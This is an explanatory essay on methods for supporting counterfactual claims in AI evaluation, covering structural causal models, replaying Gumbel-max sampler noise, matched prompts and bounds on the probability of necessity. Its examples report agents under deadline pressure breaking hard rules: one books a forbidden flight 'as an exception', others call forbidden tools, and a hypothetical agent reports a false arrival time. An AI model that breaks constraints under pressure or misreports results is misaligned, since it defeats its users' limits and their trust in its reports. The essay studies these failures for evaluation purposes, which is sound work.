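# Counterfactual claims in AI evaluation: structural causal models and matched comparisons

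## Counterfactual claims about AI systems and two ways to support them

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evaluators of AI systems often make such claims. They give a task to an agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a booking site), watch it do something unwanted, and then attribute the behavior to a factor such as a phrase in the prompt, a tool, the model version, or the training data. But they did not observe what the agent would have done had that factor been different.

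Evaluators can support a counterfactual claim about an AI system in two ways. They can describe the system as a set of equations, called a structural causal model, and compute what would have happened if the factor of interest had been different. Or they can find or create a similar case that differs in that factor and use its outcome in place of the one they couldn't observe.

### One run and three claims

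*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that had to get its user to Tokyo by 09:00 under a hard rule against air travel, with a prompt that stressed the urgency. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, retried, and got confirmation that no permitted route met the deadline. It then wrote that it had to book a flight "as an exception". In a control setting without the urgency cues, the agent also found no permitted route that met the deadline, but it refused. Jiang and Tang conclude that the violation was a "motivated cognitive shift" rather than a failure of capability.

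A simpler claim, which says nothing about psychology, is that this agent would not have booked the flight if the prompt had not emphasized the deadline. This claim is easy to confuse with two weaker ones, so all three follow.

- Unsafe actions are more common in runs whose prompts press a deadline.
- Pressing a deadline raises the average rate of unsafe actions.
- This run would have been safe if the prompt had not pressed the deadline.

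They match the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactual. Under Pearl's rule, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Association describes which things tend to occur together. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where one sees x, and a log of past runs is enough to estimate it. But the log alone can't show that mentioning a deadline causes unsafe actions, because users who mention deadlines may also assign harder tasks, and agents may take more shortcuts on hard tasks whether or not anyone mentions a deadline. Difficulty would then be a confounder, a common cause of the deadline and the unsafe action that makes them vary together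 even if the deadline has no effect on the action.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would otherwise have determined it. The notation is P(y | do(x)), and the evaluator gets at it by deciding which tasks carry the deadline. Jiang and Tang's averages are of this kind. Their measure, safety adherence, is the share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfies at each step, averaged over the steps of an episode. Between low and high pressure it fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.431 to 0.397 for Llama-3-70B. (All three models are old by now, though the design of the comparison is not.)

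Pearl writes a counterfactual as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. This probability is hard to estimate because of the condition after the bar. In the Tokyo example, we already know that the agent chose the flight, and this gives us information about that run that does not apply to a fresh batch of runs.

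### Potential outcomes and the missing one

Statisticians draw the same distinctions with potential outcomes, the outcomes that one case would have under each treatment. Y(1) is the outcome of a run with the pressed deadline and Y(0) is its outcome without it, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe. The claim about the Tokyo run is that Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The evaluator saw Y(1). *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) calls the observed outcome factual and the other counterfactual. An evaluator can normally observe only one of them for each case.

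The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], avoids this problem. It equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so we can estimate each term from a separate group of runs. If a coin flip decides which runs get the deadline, task difficulty and every other confounder will be balanced between the groups on average.

The notation assumes that "the deadline" is one definite thing and that there is no interference, which is the statistical term for one run's treatment changing another run's outcome. The first assumption is harder to meet than it looks. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) offers an agent a permitted tool and a forbidden one for the same task, then sends it messages that raise the pressure. Time is one of its six kinds of pressure, and the nearness of the deadline is only one of five factors in it. The other four are the damage from a delay, the urgency, the resources on offer and how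 often someone checks on progress. The messages also come from increasingly senior people.

Most of the models in that benchmark seldom used the forbidden tool before the pressure began; OpenAI's o3 did so in about 2.2% of scenarios. By the end of the escalation, the average across models was 46.9%. But the escalation happens within a single run of up to thirteen rounds of twelve turns. The permitted tool returns an error every time, and one forbidden call at any point counts, so a longer run gives the agent more chances to make one. The gap therefore measures the effect of the whole escalation, including the repeated failures, rather than the effect of a deadline.

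Even a clean average leaves the claim about one run open. Wu and Wang show why with survival rates in two groups of patients, and their numbers work just as well for unsafe actions in two groups of runs:

| What the run would do | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe only with the deadline | 20% | 50% |
| Unsafe only without it | 0% | 30% |
| Unsafe either way | 40% | 10% |
| Safe either way | 40% | 10% |

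In both groups, 60% of runs are unsafe with the deadline and 40% without it, so the average effect is 20 percentage points in each. Of the runs that had the deadline and were unsafe, one in three in group A (20 of every 60) would have been safe without it, compared with five in six in group B (50 of every 60). An experiment that puts each run in only one condition gives the same 60% and 40% for both groups, however many runs it has.

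Wu and Wang add that claims about one individual make sense only if we treat that individual's potential outcomes as fixed quantities. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, this assumption is more reasonable when the description of the model includes the random numbers as variables.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents inputs that the equations don't explain. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the value Y would have had if X had been x as the solution for Y after replacing the equation for X with the constant x and keeping the noise u the same. In symbols, Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u), where M_x is the original model M with the equation for X replaced.

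Since the noise is usually hidden, the calculation takes three steps. Suppose X is 1 if the prompt applies deadline pressure and 0 if it does not, and Y is the number of safety checks that an agent skips. Let Y = 2X + U, where the noise U is everything else about the run that affects Y. An evaluator observes X = 1 and Y = 5.

1. Abduction: infer the noise that was present in this case. From 5 = 2 × 1 + U it follows that U = 3.
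2. Intervention (Pearl's word here is "action"): drop whatever equation determined X and set X = 0.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model with the same noise. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

Without the deadline, this agent would still have skipped three checks. An experiment would instead estimate averages across runs. If U averages 1 over all runs, agents skip an average of three checks with a deadline and one without it, so the best guess for a fresh run without a deadline is one. The answer for this run is three because the observed outcome shows that something besides the deadline also increased the number of skipped checks.

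Wu and Wang write that the procedure requires knowing the equations and being able to use them to recover the noise. When several noise values fit the evidence, abduction yields probabilities instead of a single value. In an example from Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* (2019), a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and separate fair coin flips determine whether each is present. Striking a match therefore produces a fire half the time. If we know there is no fire, three equally likely situations remain, and only one has oxygen, so the chance that striking a match would have started a fire is one third. If a single coin flip determines both, no fire means no oxygen, and the chance is zero.

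The equations are the harder prerequisite to obtain, and experiments cannot always supply them. In Pearl's example, a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin and otherwise loses one. Heads and tails each win half the time, so the choice of guess has no average effect, but a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost. Suppose a machine instead ignores the guess and pays out at random half the time. An experiment that records only guesses and winnings gives the same results for both games, even though a winner at the machine would have won with either guess.

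Language models raise the same difficulty. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two sets of equations can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. A model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) don't determine how the sampler turns random numbers into a choice, so generating a counterfactual text requires specifying the sampler too. They use the Gumbel-max sampler, which adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

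*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) models a whole agent with two equations. The first, f_A, gives the agent's action as a function of the current state (the prompt and the model's parameters) and a noise term. The second, f_S, gives the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a separate noise term for the environment. In the Tokyo case, f_A would cover the language model with its sampler, and f_S the rail search and the booking site. Many noise values lead to the same token, so the observed action does not determine the noise value, and the counterfactual is a distribution over possible actions. Pona and colleagues also require that individual counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, match the result of the intervention. This check is necessary but weak, since the coin game and the random machine both pass it.

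### Matched proxies

Most evaluators use a matched proxy instead of writing equations. A matched proxy is an observed case that stands in for the unobserved counterfactual because it shares chosen features with the original. The term is a working label for what researchers call matching, control arms, approximate counterfactuals or proxy experiments, depending on the field. Matched proxies have four common forms.

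The most direct matched comparison is between a prompt and an edited version of it. Jiang and Tang's control without urgency cues is one example. In another, Sehwag and colleagues gave forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the tools' functions and the warnings about them unchanged. They renamed one tool with "force_privilege_escalation" in its name to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", for instance. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of scenarios under the alarming names and in 59.3% under the mild ones. This is good evidence for an average effect of the names, because so little else changed.

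A repeated run starts the same system again from the same point. An evaluator can change something, such as removing a tool, and use the new run as the stand-in. She can also rerun the system unchanged to measure how much the outcome varies by chance, which she needs to know before she reads much into a single pair. Suppose the Tokyo agent booked the flight in six out of ten repeats of the urgent prompt. One refusal without the urgency would then be weak evidence that the urgency made a difference, since four of the ten urgent runs also ended without a booking. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses games to show that answering a counterfactual question requires knowing whether the changed game gets the same die roll or a new one. An ordinary rerun is like a game with a new roll, because the system's random choices are made again.

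Sometimes an evaluator cannot run an experiment and instead searches logs for a similar case, a run of the same model on the same kind of task without a deadline. Because nobody assigned the deadline, confounders could explain a difference in outcomes. The comparison therefore requires exchangeability, meaning that the compared groups would have had the same average outcomes under the same treatment.

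When the factor of interest is a property of the model itself, such as its size or training data, the stand-in has to be a similar model, and these matches are often loose. Jiang and Tang argue that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline in safety, partly because the more capable models in their test wrote more elaborate justifications for breaking rules. Their closest match is Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which belong to the same family. Safety adherence fell by 0.104 for the smaller model and 0.130 for the larger, a small difference in the direction they predict. Llama-3-70B fits the argument badly, because it scored higher than Qwen3-32B on rationalisation (3.5 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5) but its safety adherence fell by only 0.034. Models from different developers differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the gap between them to reasoning.

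### What is unusual about AI systems

Pearl argues that experiments cannot answer retrospective questions because "we cannot re-run an experiment on subjects" who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. Evaluators can often re-run an AI system, because a run normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. They can copy the model, restore the prompt and change one word.

Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, use this to produce data that medicine cannot supply. In one set-up, with fourteen variables about breast cancer, they use a language model to generate therapy plans for the same simulated patient under different levels of PD-L1, a protein in the tumour. They can do this because they record each patient's background values when they generate the patient. Their procedure holds fixed only those values and the variables that the change does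 not affect. It resamples everything downstream from the model's probabilities, so two runs with the same PD-L1 level could produce different plans for the same patient. The researcher still has to decide how much of the randomness to hold fixed, even with a system that can be copied at will.

The equations can also be available. Someone who has the weights, the sampler's code and the random seed has all of f_A, which is far more than a doctor has for a patient. Evaluators who use a commercial model through its public interface usually have none of these. The environment's equations are even harder to get. A live booking site changes its prices and seats, other people use it, and the evaluator doesn't know its noise terms. Sehwag and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating the whole environment, including the error messages.

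Training history is usually the hardest factor to vary. Bynum and Cho treat the training data as a common cause of every variable the language model generates, and editing a prompt does not remove that cause. An evaluator would have to retrain the model with some of that data left out, which few can afford at the scale of current models.

For the Tokyo run, an evaluator with open weights, a recorded seed and a simulated booking site could remove the urgent wording, reuse the random numbers and see whether the agent still books the flight. If the model is hosted and the websites are live, she can only collect more control runs to estimate how often such agents break the rule.

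## Computing what a language model would have written

To replay the Tokyo run without its urgent wording, an evaluator needs equations for how a language model turns a prompt into text. The model produces one token at a time. At each step, a neural network uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

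Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write this loop as an SCM. Step i has three equations:

- D_i = f_D(S_{i−1}). The network f_D turns the text so far, S_{i−1}, into token probabilities D_i.
- T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i). The sampler f_T turns the probabilities and some noise U_i into a token T_i.
- S_i is S_{i−1} with T_i added at the end.

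All of the chance is in U_i. Once we fix the prompt and the noise, only one text can come out.

The equations leave open what f_T looks like inside. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max sampler, as Ravfogel and colleagues do:

T_i = argmax_t (log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t})

The sum in brackets is token t's score, and the sampler picks the token with the highest score. Each noise value is a separate draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, where the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This distribution makes the sampler pick each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Ravfogel and colleagues show that no other noise distribution does this, provided that there are more than two tokens and that the sampler adds independent noise from one distribution for each token. Other kinds of sampler can also match the probabilities, so using this one is still an assumption.

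### One token by hand

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the noise is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding the noise to the natural logarithm of each probability gives A a score of −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 and B a score of −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the sampler picks A.

With a different prompt, the network might give A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7. If the noise stays the same, A scores −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90 and B scores −0.36 + 0.5 = 0.14, so the sampler picks B. The model wrote A in this run, but it would have written B with the other prompt.

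In a longer text, the network would then compute the next probabilities from an input that contains B instead of A. One switched token can therefore change everything after it, even though the noise is the same.

### Counterfactual stability

Suppose instead that the new prompt had raised A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7. It would be odd to conclude that the model would have written B, since the change made A more likely. Counterfactual stability rules this out. If the model originally wrote A, it can switch to B only if the change multiplied B's probability by a larger factor than A's.

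The Gumbel-max sampler has this property. A's lead over B is log(D_A / D_B) + U_A − U_B, and the noise terms U_A and U_B stay the same. If A's probability is multiplied by at least as large a factor as B's, the logarithm can't fall, so B can't overtake A. In the worked example, A's probability halved while B's rose, so the switch was possible.

Deployed systems often sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes p. Chatzi and colleagues warn that either method can break stability. For example, suppose k = 2 and the probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. The list contains A and B, and the model samples A because its noise is high. A new prompt then changes the probabilities to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. A has kept five sixths of its probability and B only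 seven tenths, so a switch from A to B would violate stability. But the list now contains only B and C, so the model samples B whenever B's score is higher than C's.

Ravfogel and colleagues treat the cut-off as part of the network's computation, in effect giving the excluded tokens a probability of practically zero. On that reading, A's probability fell to almost zero, so the switch to B breaks no rule. Either way, a token can disappear from the counterfactual text because it dropped one place in the ranking, and an evaluator who replays a run has to apply the same cut-off as the original system.

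Stability is also a choice rather than a fact about language models. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

### Replaying recorded noise

The most direct way to keep the noise fixed is to record it. That would mean storing one number for every token in the vocabulary at every step, which soon adds up. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step instead. In PyTorch, the software library they use as their example, that state is only 16 integers, and the program can regenerate all of the step's noise from it. To find out what the model would have written had token i been different, their algorithm

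1. copies the original tokens before position i,
2. puts the new token at position i, and
3. for each later position, restores the generator's saved state, regenerates the noise, computes new probabilities from the altered text and picks the token with the highest score.

Saving the seed, the single number that sets the random number generator's starting state, is enough only if both runs begin generating at the same position in the answer, for instance when the evaluator changes the prompt and lets the model answer from the start. Suppose instead that a model answers a question about its favorite color with "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea," and an evaluator changes "blue" to "purple" and has the model continue from there. If each word is one token, the next token is the sixth. Restarting from the seed would give it the noise that originally picked "My", and every later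 token would get the wrong noise too.

Even with the saved states, the replay matches noise to words by position. If the altered text uses one extra word to express the same thing, each later word gets the noise originally used for the word after it, and from there on the replay is hardly different from a fresh run.

Chatzi and colleagues tried the algorithm on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, two small models with public weights. In one test, Llama had written a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island, touches the treasure and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the plot then changed so that Maeve wishes for her lost love to return, and he does. Deleting the word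 "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

Since the noise was the same, changing the name changed the ending in this run. But with different noise, Maeve's story might have ended as Lyra's did here.

Their larger test used 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered answers. After each replacement, they regenerated the text once with fresh noise and once with the original noise. They then measured the edit distance to the original answer, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. For both models, the texts regenerated with the original noise were closer to the original answers. This held across a range of temperatures (a higher temperature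 spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens) and with top-k and top-p sampling, even though the guarantee doesn't apply to those methods.

They also tried an older sampler, which puts the tokens in a fixed order and uses a single random number to pick a point along their cumulative probabilities. Replaying the original noise still gave texts closer to the original than fresh noise did, though not as close as with Gumbel-max. These results show that the method works as intended, but they can't show that the counterfactuals are correct, because a sampler with counterfactual stability favors the original tokens by construction.

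The application closest to an evaluation is a test for bias. Chatzi and colleagues had both models invent census records, which gave 114 usable people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. Each record listed the person's sex before occupation and income. They then changed the sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most of Llama's men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of its women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing the two groups' medians would not have shown this.

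They also separated the total effect of a person's sex on income from the direct effect. For the total effect, they replayed everything after the person's sex, which lets the occupation change too. For the direct effect, they kept every other attribute that comes before income and regenerated from there. Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more from person to person. An evaluator could estimate the average effects with fresh noise, given enough runs, but replaying the same noise also gives the effect for each invented person.

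### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Often nobody recorded the noise. A log of an agent's run normally contains the text and nothing about the random number generator. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text, which is the abduction step from Pearl's procedure. At each position they know which token won, and they draw noise values that are consistent with that win:

1. Draw the winning token's score. When the scores use log-probabilities, as above, it follows a standard Gumbel distribution whatever the probabilities are.
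2. Draw a score for each other token from a Gumbel distribution centered on its own log-probability, and cut off so that it can't exceed the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its score. The remainder is the noise.

In the two-token example, suppose the evaluator knows only that A won with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She might draw a score of 0.5 for A and −0.4 for B, which gives noise of 1.01 and 0.52. Under the new probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, A would then score −0.19 and B 0.16, and B would win. Had she drawn 1.5 for A instead, the noise for A would be 2.01 and A would still win, with 0.81. Both draws fit what she saw, so the result is a probability. It depends on how much she knows about the original run:

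| What the evaluator knows about the original run | Chance that the model would still have written A |
|---|---|
| The noise was 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B | 0% |
| The sampler picked A | 50% |
| Nothing | 30% |

The 50% comes from a property of the Gumbel-max sampler with two tokens. Any noise that makes A win at a probability of 0.3 also makes it win at 0.6. Out of every 100 runs, A therefore wins 60 with the old prompt and keeps 30 of those with the new one. Pona and colleagues note that conditioning on the observed token in this way always raises its counterfactual probability, here from 30% to 50%. (Their own method compares the meanings of actions instead of single tokens.)

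Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to ask what a text would have looked like if an altered model had written it. Researchers have several techniques for changing one thing about a model, and ideally nothing else would change. Ravfogel and colleagues tested three kinds:

- MEMIT, which edits a fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. They used it on GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and separately to move koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
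- Steering, which shifts the network's internal activations while it runs. They steered LLaMA3-8b towards honesty, and both models towards treating biographies of men like biographies of women.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions. They compared LLaMA3-8b with its instruction-tuned version.

They gave each original model the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had it continue for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and reused it to generate a counterpart from the altered model. Since the sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre or koalas, an edit limited to those subjects should not have changed the continuations.

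MEMIT came closest to a narrow change, with an edit distance of 10–15%. For each of the two MEMIT edits, four of five randomly sampled sentences stayed the same. In the one that changed after the koala edit, a moth's range strangely moved from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy. In the corresponding samples for the steered and instruction-tuned models, every sentence changed. This is unsurprising for instruction tuning, which nobody expects to be narrow, but more worrying for steering, which people use because it seems to leave the rest of the model unchanged. The two models tested were small and old by the standards of later work, but the method works on any model with public weights.

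This design gives better evidence than a comparison of ordinary outputs. The unaltered model would reproduce every sentence exactly if run with the inferred noise, so any difference comes from the alteration. If the noise were fresh, the sentences would differ even if the alteration had done nothing. Edit distance is a crude measure of the size of the effect. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, small differences in token choice build up as the text goes on, so a large distance may come from a slight change in the probabilities at one early token.

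To test whether the Louvre edit had worked, they collected 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL placed the museum in Paris and generated the counterfactual for each. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals put the museum in Rome, and the rest still had it in Paris. Some of those that moved it to Rome changed other details too. In one, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

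### Sharing noise between models and between prompts

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) later used the same sampler to compare two models, giving both the same prompt and the same noise. In their example, an evaluator compares two models without knowing that they are copies of each other. The copies give identical answers when they share noise, but with separate noise they will answer some questions differently, and the evaluator may need many runs to establish that they are equally accurate.

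Different but related models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions when they share noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues estimated the gap between Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer science questions. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error than with separate noise. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones.

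Shared noise doesn't change the average difference in accuracy, but it can change how often one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to 500 open-ended questions. With separate noise, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself. With shared noise, the two tied more often on individual questions, but the uncompressed model ranked first alone. The researchers suggest that a model's lead under separate noise may not be genuine. That seems too strong, because the two rankings measure different things, and a user who asks each model once gets separate noise.

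Two papers change the prompt instead. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the model's input and reuses the same noise to produce a counterfactual version of the work. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the equations to an agent and its environment, so that users can ask what would have happened if they had made a different request.

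### The case for an ordinary rerun

Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that most of this machinery is unnecessary. On his account, an evaluator can find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt by giving it that prompt, and the original output makes no difference to the answer. So in the two-token example, the chance that the model would still have written A is 30%, even if the evaluator saw it write A.

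His argument assumes that sampling is real chance, with no hidden noise behind it. An observed outcome then shows only what followed from the actual circumstances, not what would have followed from others. Every token in an answer depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the circumstances of every token. Observations from the original run therefore can't show what the model would have written under a different prompt.

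Beckers also objects that the Gumbel method assumes one can replace a model's sampler without changing the model. He regards counterfactual stability as a bias towards outputs close to the original, which suits some purposes but not others. Someone who wants to explain an output may look for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different output, and a method that favors the original tokens makes such changes harder to find.

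The objection about samplers is strong when an evaluator infers the noise from a text without knowing which sampler produced it. It is much weaker if the system used a Gumbel-max sampler and someone saved the sampler's state, because the noise is then a fact about the run, like the prompt. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, PyTorch's default sampler for choosing among a set of options uses the Gumbel-max method. Beckers accepts that the computers running these models are deterministic and that known noise values would determine the counterfactual. He considers it impractical to obtain those values because a language model does not record its own computation, but an evaluator who runs the model herself can record it.

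Treating a single rerun as the counterfactual can also mislead in practice, because its output may differ from the original by chance even if the change to the prompt had no effect. Rerunning both prompts many times avoids this mistake but measures an average effect. The replay, where available, is better for determining whether a particular run would have gone differently.

### Changing the network from inside

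Activation patching applies the same kind of reasoning to the network f_D itself. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a component's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. If the copied activations restore the behavior seen with the first prompt, the component is sufficient for that behavior in that comparison. If replacing the component's activations removes the behavior, the component is necessary. The network serves as its own causal model, with every equation known and no noise, so the researcher can compute the result of the intervention exactly. The result is harder to interpret, because several different sets of components may pass the same test and a patched network may be in a state that no real prompt would produce. Ravfogel and colleagues add that most work of this kind stays at the level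 of interventions. Researchers usually examine the most likely output after the change, which does not show how a particular text sampled by chance would have changed.

### What access an evaluator needs

To replay a run, an evaluator needs the probability of every token at every step, and either a record of the sampler's state or control over the sampler from the start. If she infers the noise instead, she doesn't need the sampler's state, but she does need the original text, the probabilities it was sampled from, and the probabilities after the change. To patch activations, she needs the model's weights. She can do all of this easily with an open model on her own hardware.

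Commercial providers could make some of this computation possible without releasing their weights. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that sampling with shared noise requires only next-token probabilities, which a provider could use in its own evaluations or share with a benchmarking platform. An outside evaluator could also run a Gumbel-max sampler on her own computer, requesting one token at a time, if the interface returned the full list of probabilities and let her continue from a partial answer. If it returned only the most likely tokens, she could do this approximately, with the same problem as top-k sampling.

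With an interface that returns only text, she can rerun each prompt many times and compare how often the behavior occurs. If the provider lets her set the temperature to zero, the model picks the most likely token at each step, at least approximately, so one rerun with the changed prompt gives the counterfactual for a run at temperature zero. If the Tokyo agent booked its flight at a higher temperature, however, the booking may have depended on a token that was not the most likely one.

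## What a structural model adds to a comparison of two sets of runs

Suppose an evaluator can only rerun prompts. She runs an agent on the same task a thousand times with a cue in the prompt, such as a pressing deadline, and a thousand times without it. The agent acts unsafely in 30% of the runs with the cue and 10% of the runs without it, so the average effect of the cue is 20 percentage points. She then opens one of the 300 unsafe transcripts from the runs with the cue and wants to know whether that run would have been safe without the cue.

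We can learn from the two rates how often each outcome occurs in each condition, but not how a given run would have turned out in the other condition, as Wu and Wang's two groups of runs showed. The runs that would be unsafe without the cue could also be unsafe with it, or they could be safe with it.

### The range that two rates allow

Let q be the share of runs that would be unsafe either way. Once we know the two rates, q determines everything else:

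| | Unsafe without the cue | Safe without the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe with the cue | q | 30% − q | 30% |
| Safe with the cue | 10% − q | 60% + q | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 10%. Of the runs that were unsafe with the cue, the fraction that would have been safe without it is (30% − q) / 30%. This fraction ranges from 67%, if q is 10%, to 100%, if q is 0.

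Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this fraction the probability of necessity, or PN. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Write p₁ for the rate with the cue and p₀ for the rate without it. If the evaluator assigned the cue at random, so that nothing confounds the comparison, their bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

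With 30% and 10%, this again gives a range of 67% to 100%. Tian and Pearl also prove that the bounds are sharp, so nobody can tighten them without adding an assumption. For the two groups of runs in Wu and Wang's table, with rates of 60% and 40%, the range is one third to 100%. Group A's value is one third, the lower bound, and group B's is five in six.

The lower bound is useful even without a structural model. When the cue raises the rate, the bound equals 1 − p₀/p₁, so it exceeds one half when the cue more than doubles the rate. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often used a doubled risk as the criterion for legal responsibility, and that this is a conservative reading of "more probable than not". In the example the cue triples the rate, so the evaluator can say that an unsafe run picked at random from the cue condition would more likely than not have been safe without the cue.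 If the rate without the cue had been 20%, the lower bound would have been only 33%, which is too low to support that conclusion.

To get a single figure, she has to make an assumption about the pairing, usually monotonicity, which here means that the cue never turns an unsafe run into a safe one. The bottom left cell of the table is then empty, q is 10%, and PN is 67%. Epidemiologists often report this quantity as the "attributable fraction", and Tian and Pearl complain that epidemiologists rarely state the assumption behind it. Monotonicity isn't obviously true of agents. Deadline pressure might make an agent give up early in some runs, before the step at which it would have broken a rule.

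### One pair of rates, several answers

A known sampler can supply the pairing. Suppose the agent chooses between a safe and an unsafe action in a single draw. With a Gumbel-max sampler, as in the earlier two-token example, any noise that makes the agent act unsafely when the probability of the unsafe action is 10% also makes it act unsafely when that probability is 30%. So q is 10%, and PN is 67%. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduces counterfactual stability and proves the general result that stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes.

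Independent reruns give a different number. If the evaluator reruns each unsafe run without the cue and with fresh noise, 90% of the reruns will be safe, because 90% of all runs without the cue are safe. In the table, this makes q 30% × 10% = 3%, so 27 of every 30 unsafe runs have a safe counterpart.

Both percentages are correct answers to different questions. The 67% is the share of unsafe runs in which removing the cue would have changed the outcome if the random numbers had stayed the same. The 90% is the probability that a new run without the cue will be safe, whatever happened in the original run. If the evaluator reran the unsafe runs with the cue still in place, 70% of them would come out safe just because the random numbers changed. Anyone who quotes the 90% as evidence about the cue should also quote the 70%.

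Real agents choose among more than two options, and then even the Gumbel-max sampler need not give 67%. Suppose that with the cue the agent books a forbidden flight in 30% of runs and otherwise stops and tells the user that the task is impossible. Without the cue it never books the flight, but in 10% of runs it reports a false arrival time, and otherwise it stops. Booking and misreporting are both unsafe, so the rates are still 30% and 10%. PN now depends on the details of the sampler:

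| How the sampler draws | Unsafe either way (q) | Unsafe cue runs that would have been safe without it |
|---|---|---|
| One random number; order: flight, false report, stop | 10% | 67% |
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 4.9% | 84% |
| Any sampler, fresh noise | 3% | 90% |
| One random number; order: flight, stop, false report | 0% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows use the older kind of sampler, in which a single random number picks a point along the cumulative probabilities. In the top row, numbers below 0.1 lead to the flight with the cue and to the false report without it. In the bottom row, numbers below 0.3 lead to the flight with the cue and numbers above 0.9 lead to the false report without it, so no run is unsafe both with and without the cue. The order of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary, but changing it here moves the answer from one end of the Tian-Pearl range to the other.

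Gumbel-max gives a result in between. In a run where the flight was selected, the noise for stopping was probably low. That raises the chance of the false report once the cue is gone from one in ten to about one in six.

Oberst and Sontag use the same kind of reordering in an example with four outcomes. They observe outcome 2 and then change the probabilities. With the outcomes in one order, the counterfactual is certainly outcome 3, but after swapping the last two outcomes, it is certainly outcome 4. The first answer is odd because the change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Assuming counterfactual stability rules out such answers, but data can't confirm that assumption.

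### Why more runs don't narrow the range

Each run records one safe or unsafe outcome in only one condition, so the probability of any set of tallies depends only on the unsafe rates in the two conditions. Every value of q between 0 and 10% therefore fits the data equally well. Another million runs would give more precise estimates of the 30% and 10% rates, but would not narrow the range from 67% to 100%.

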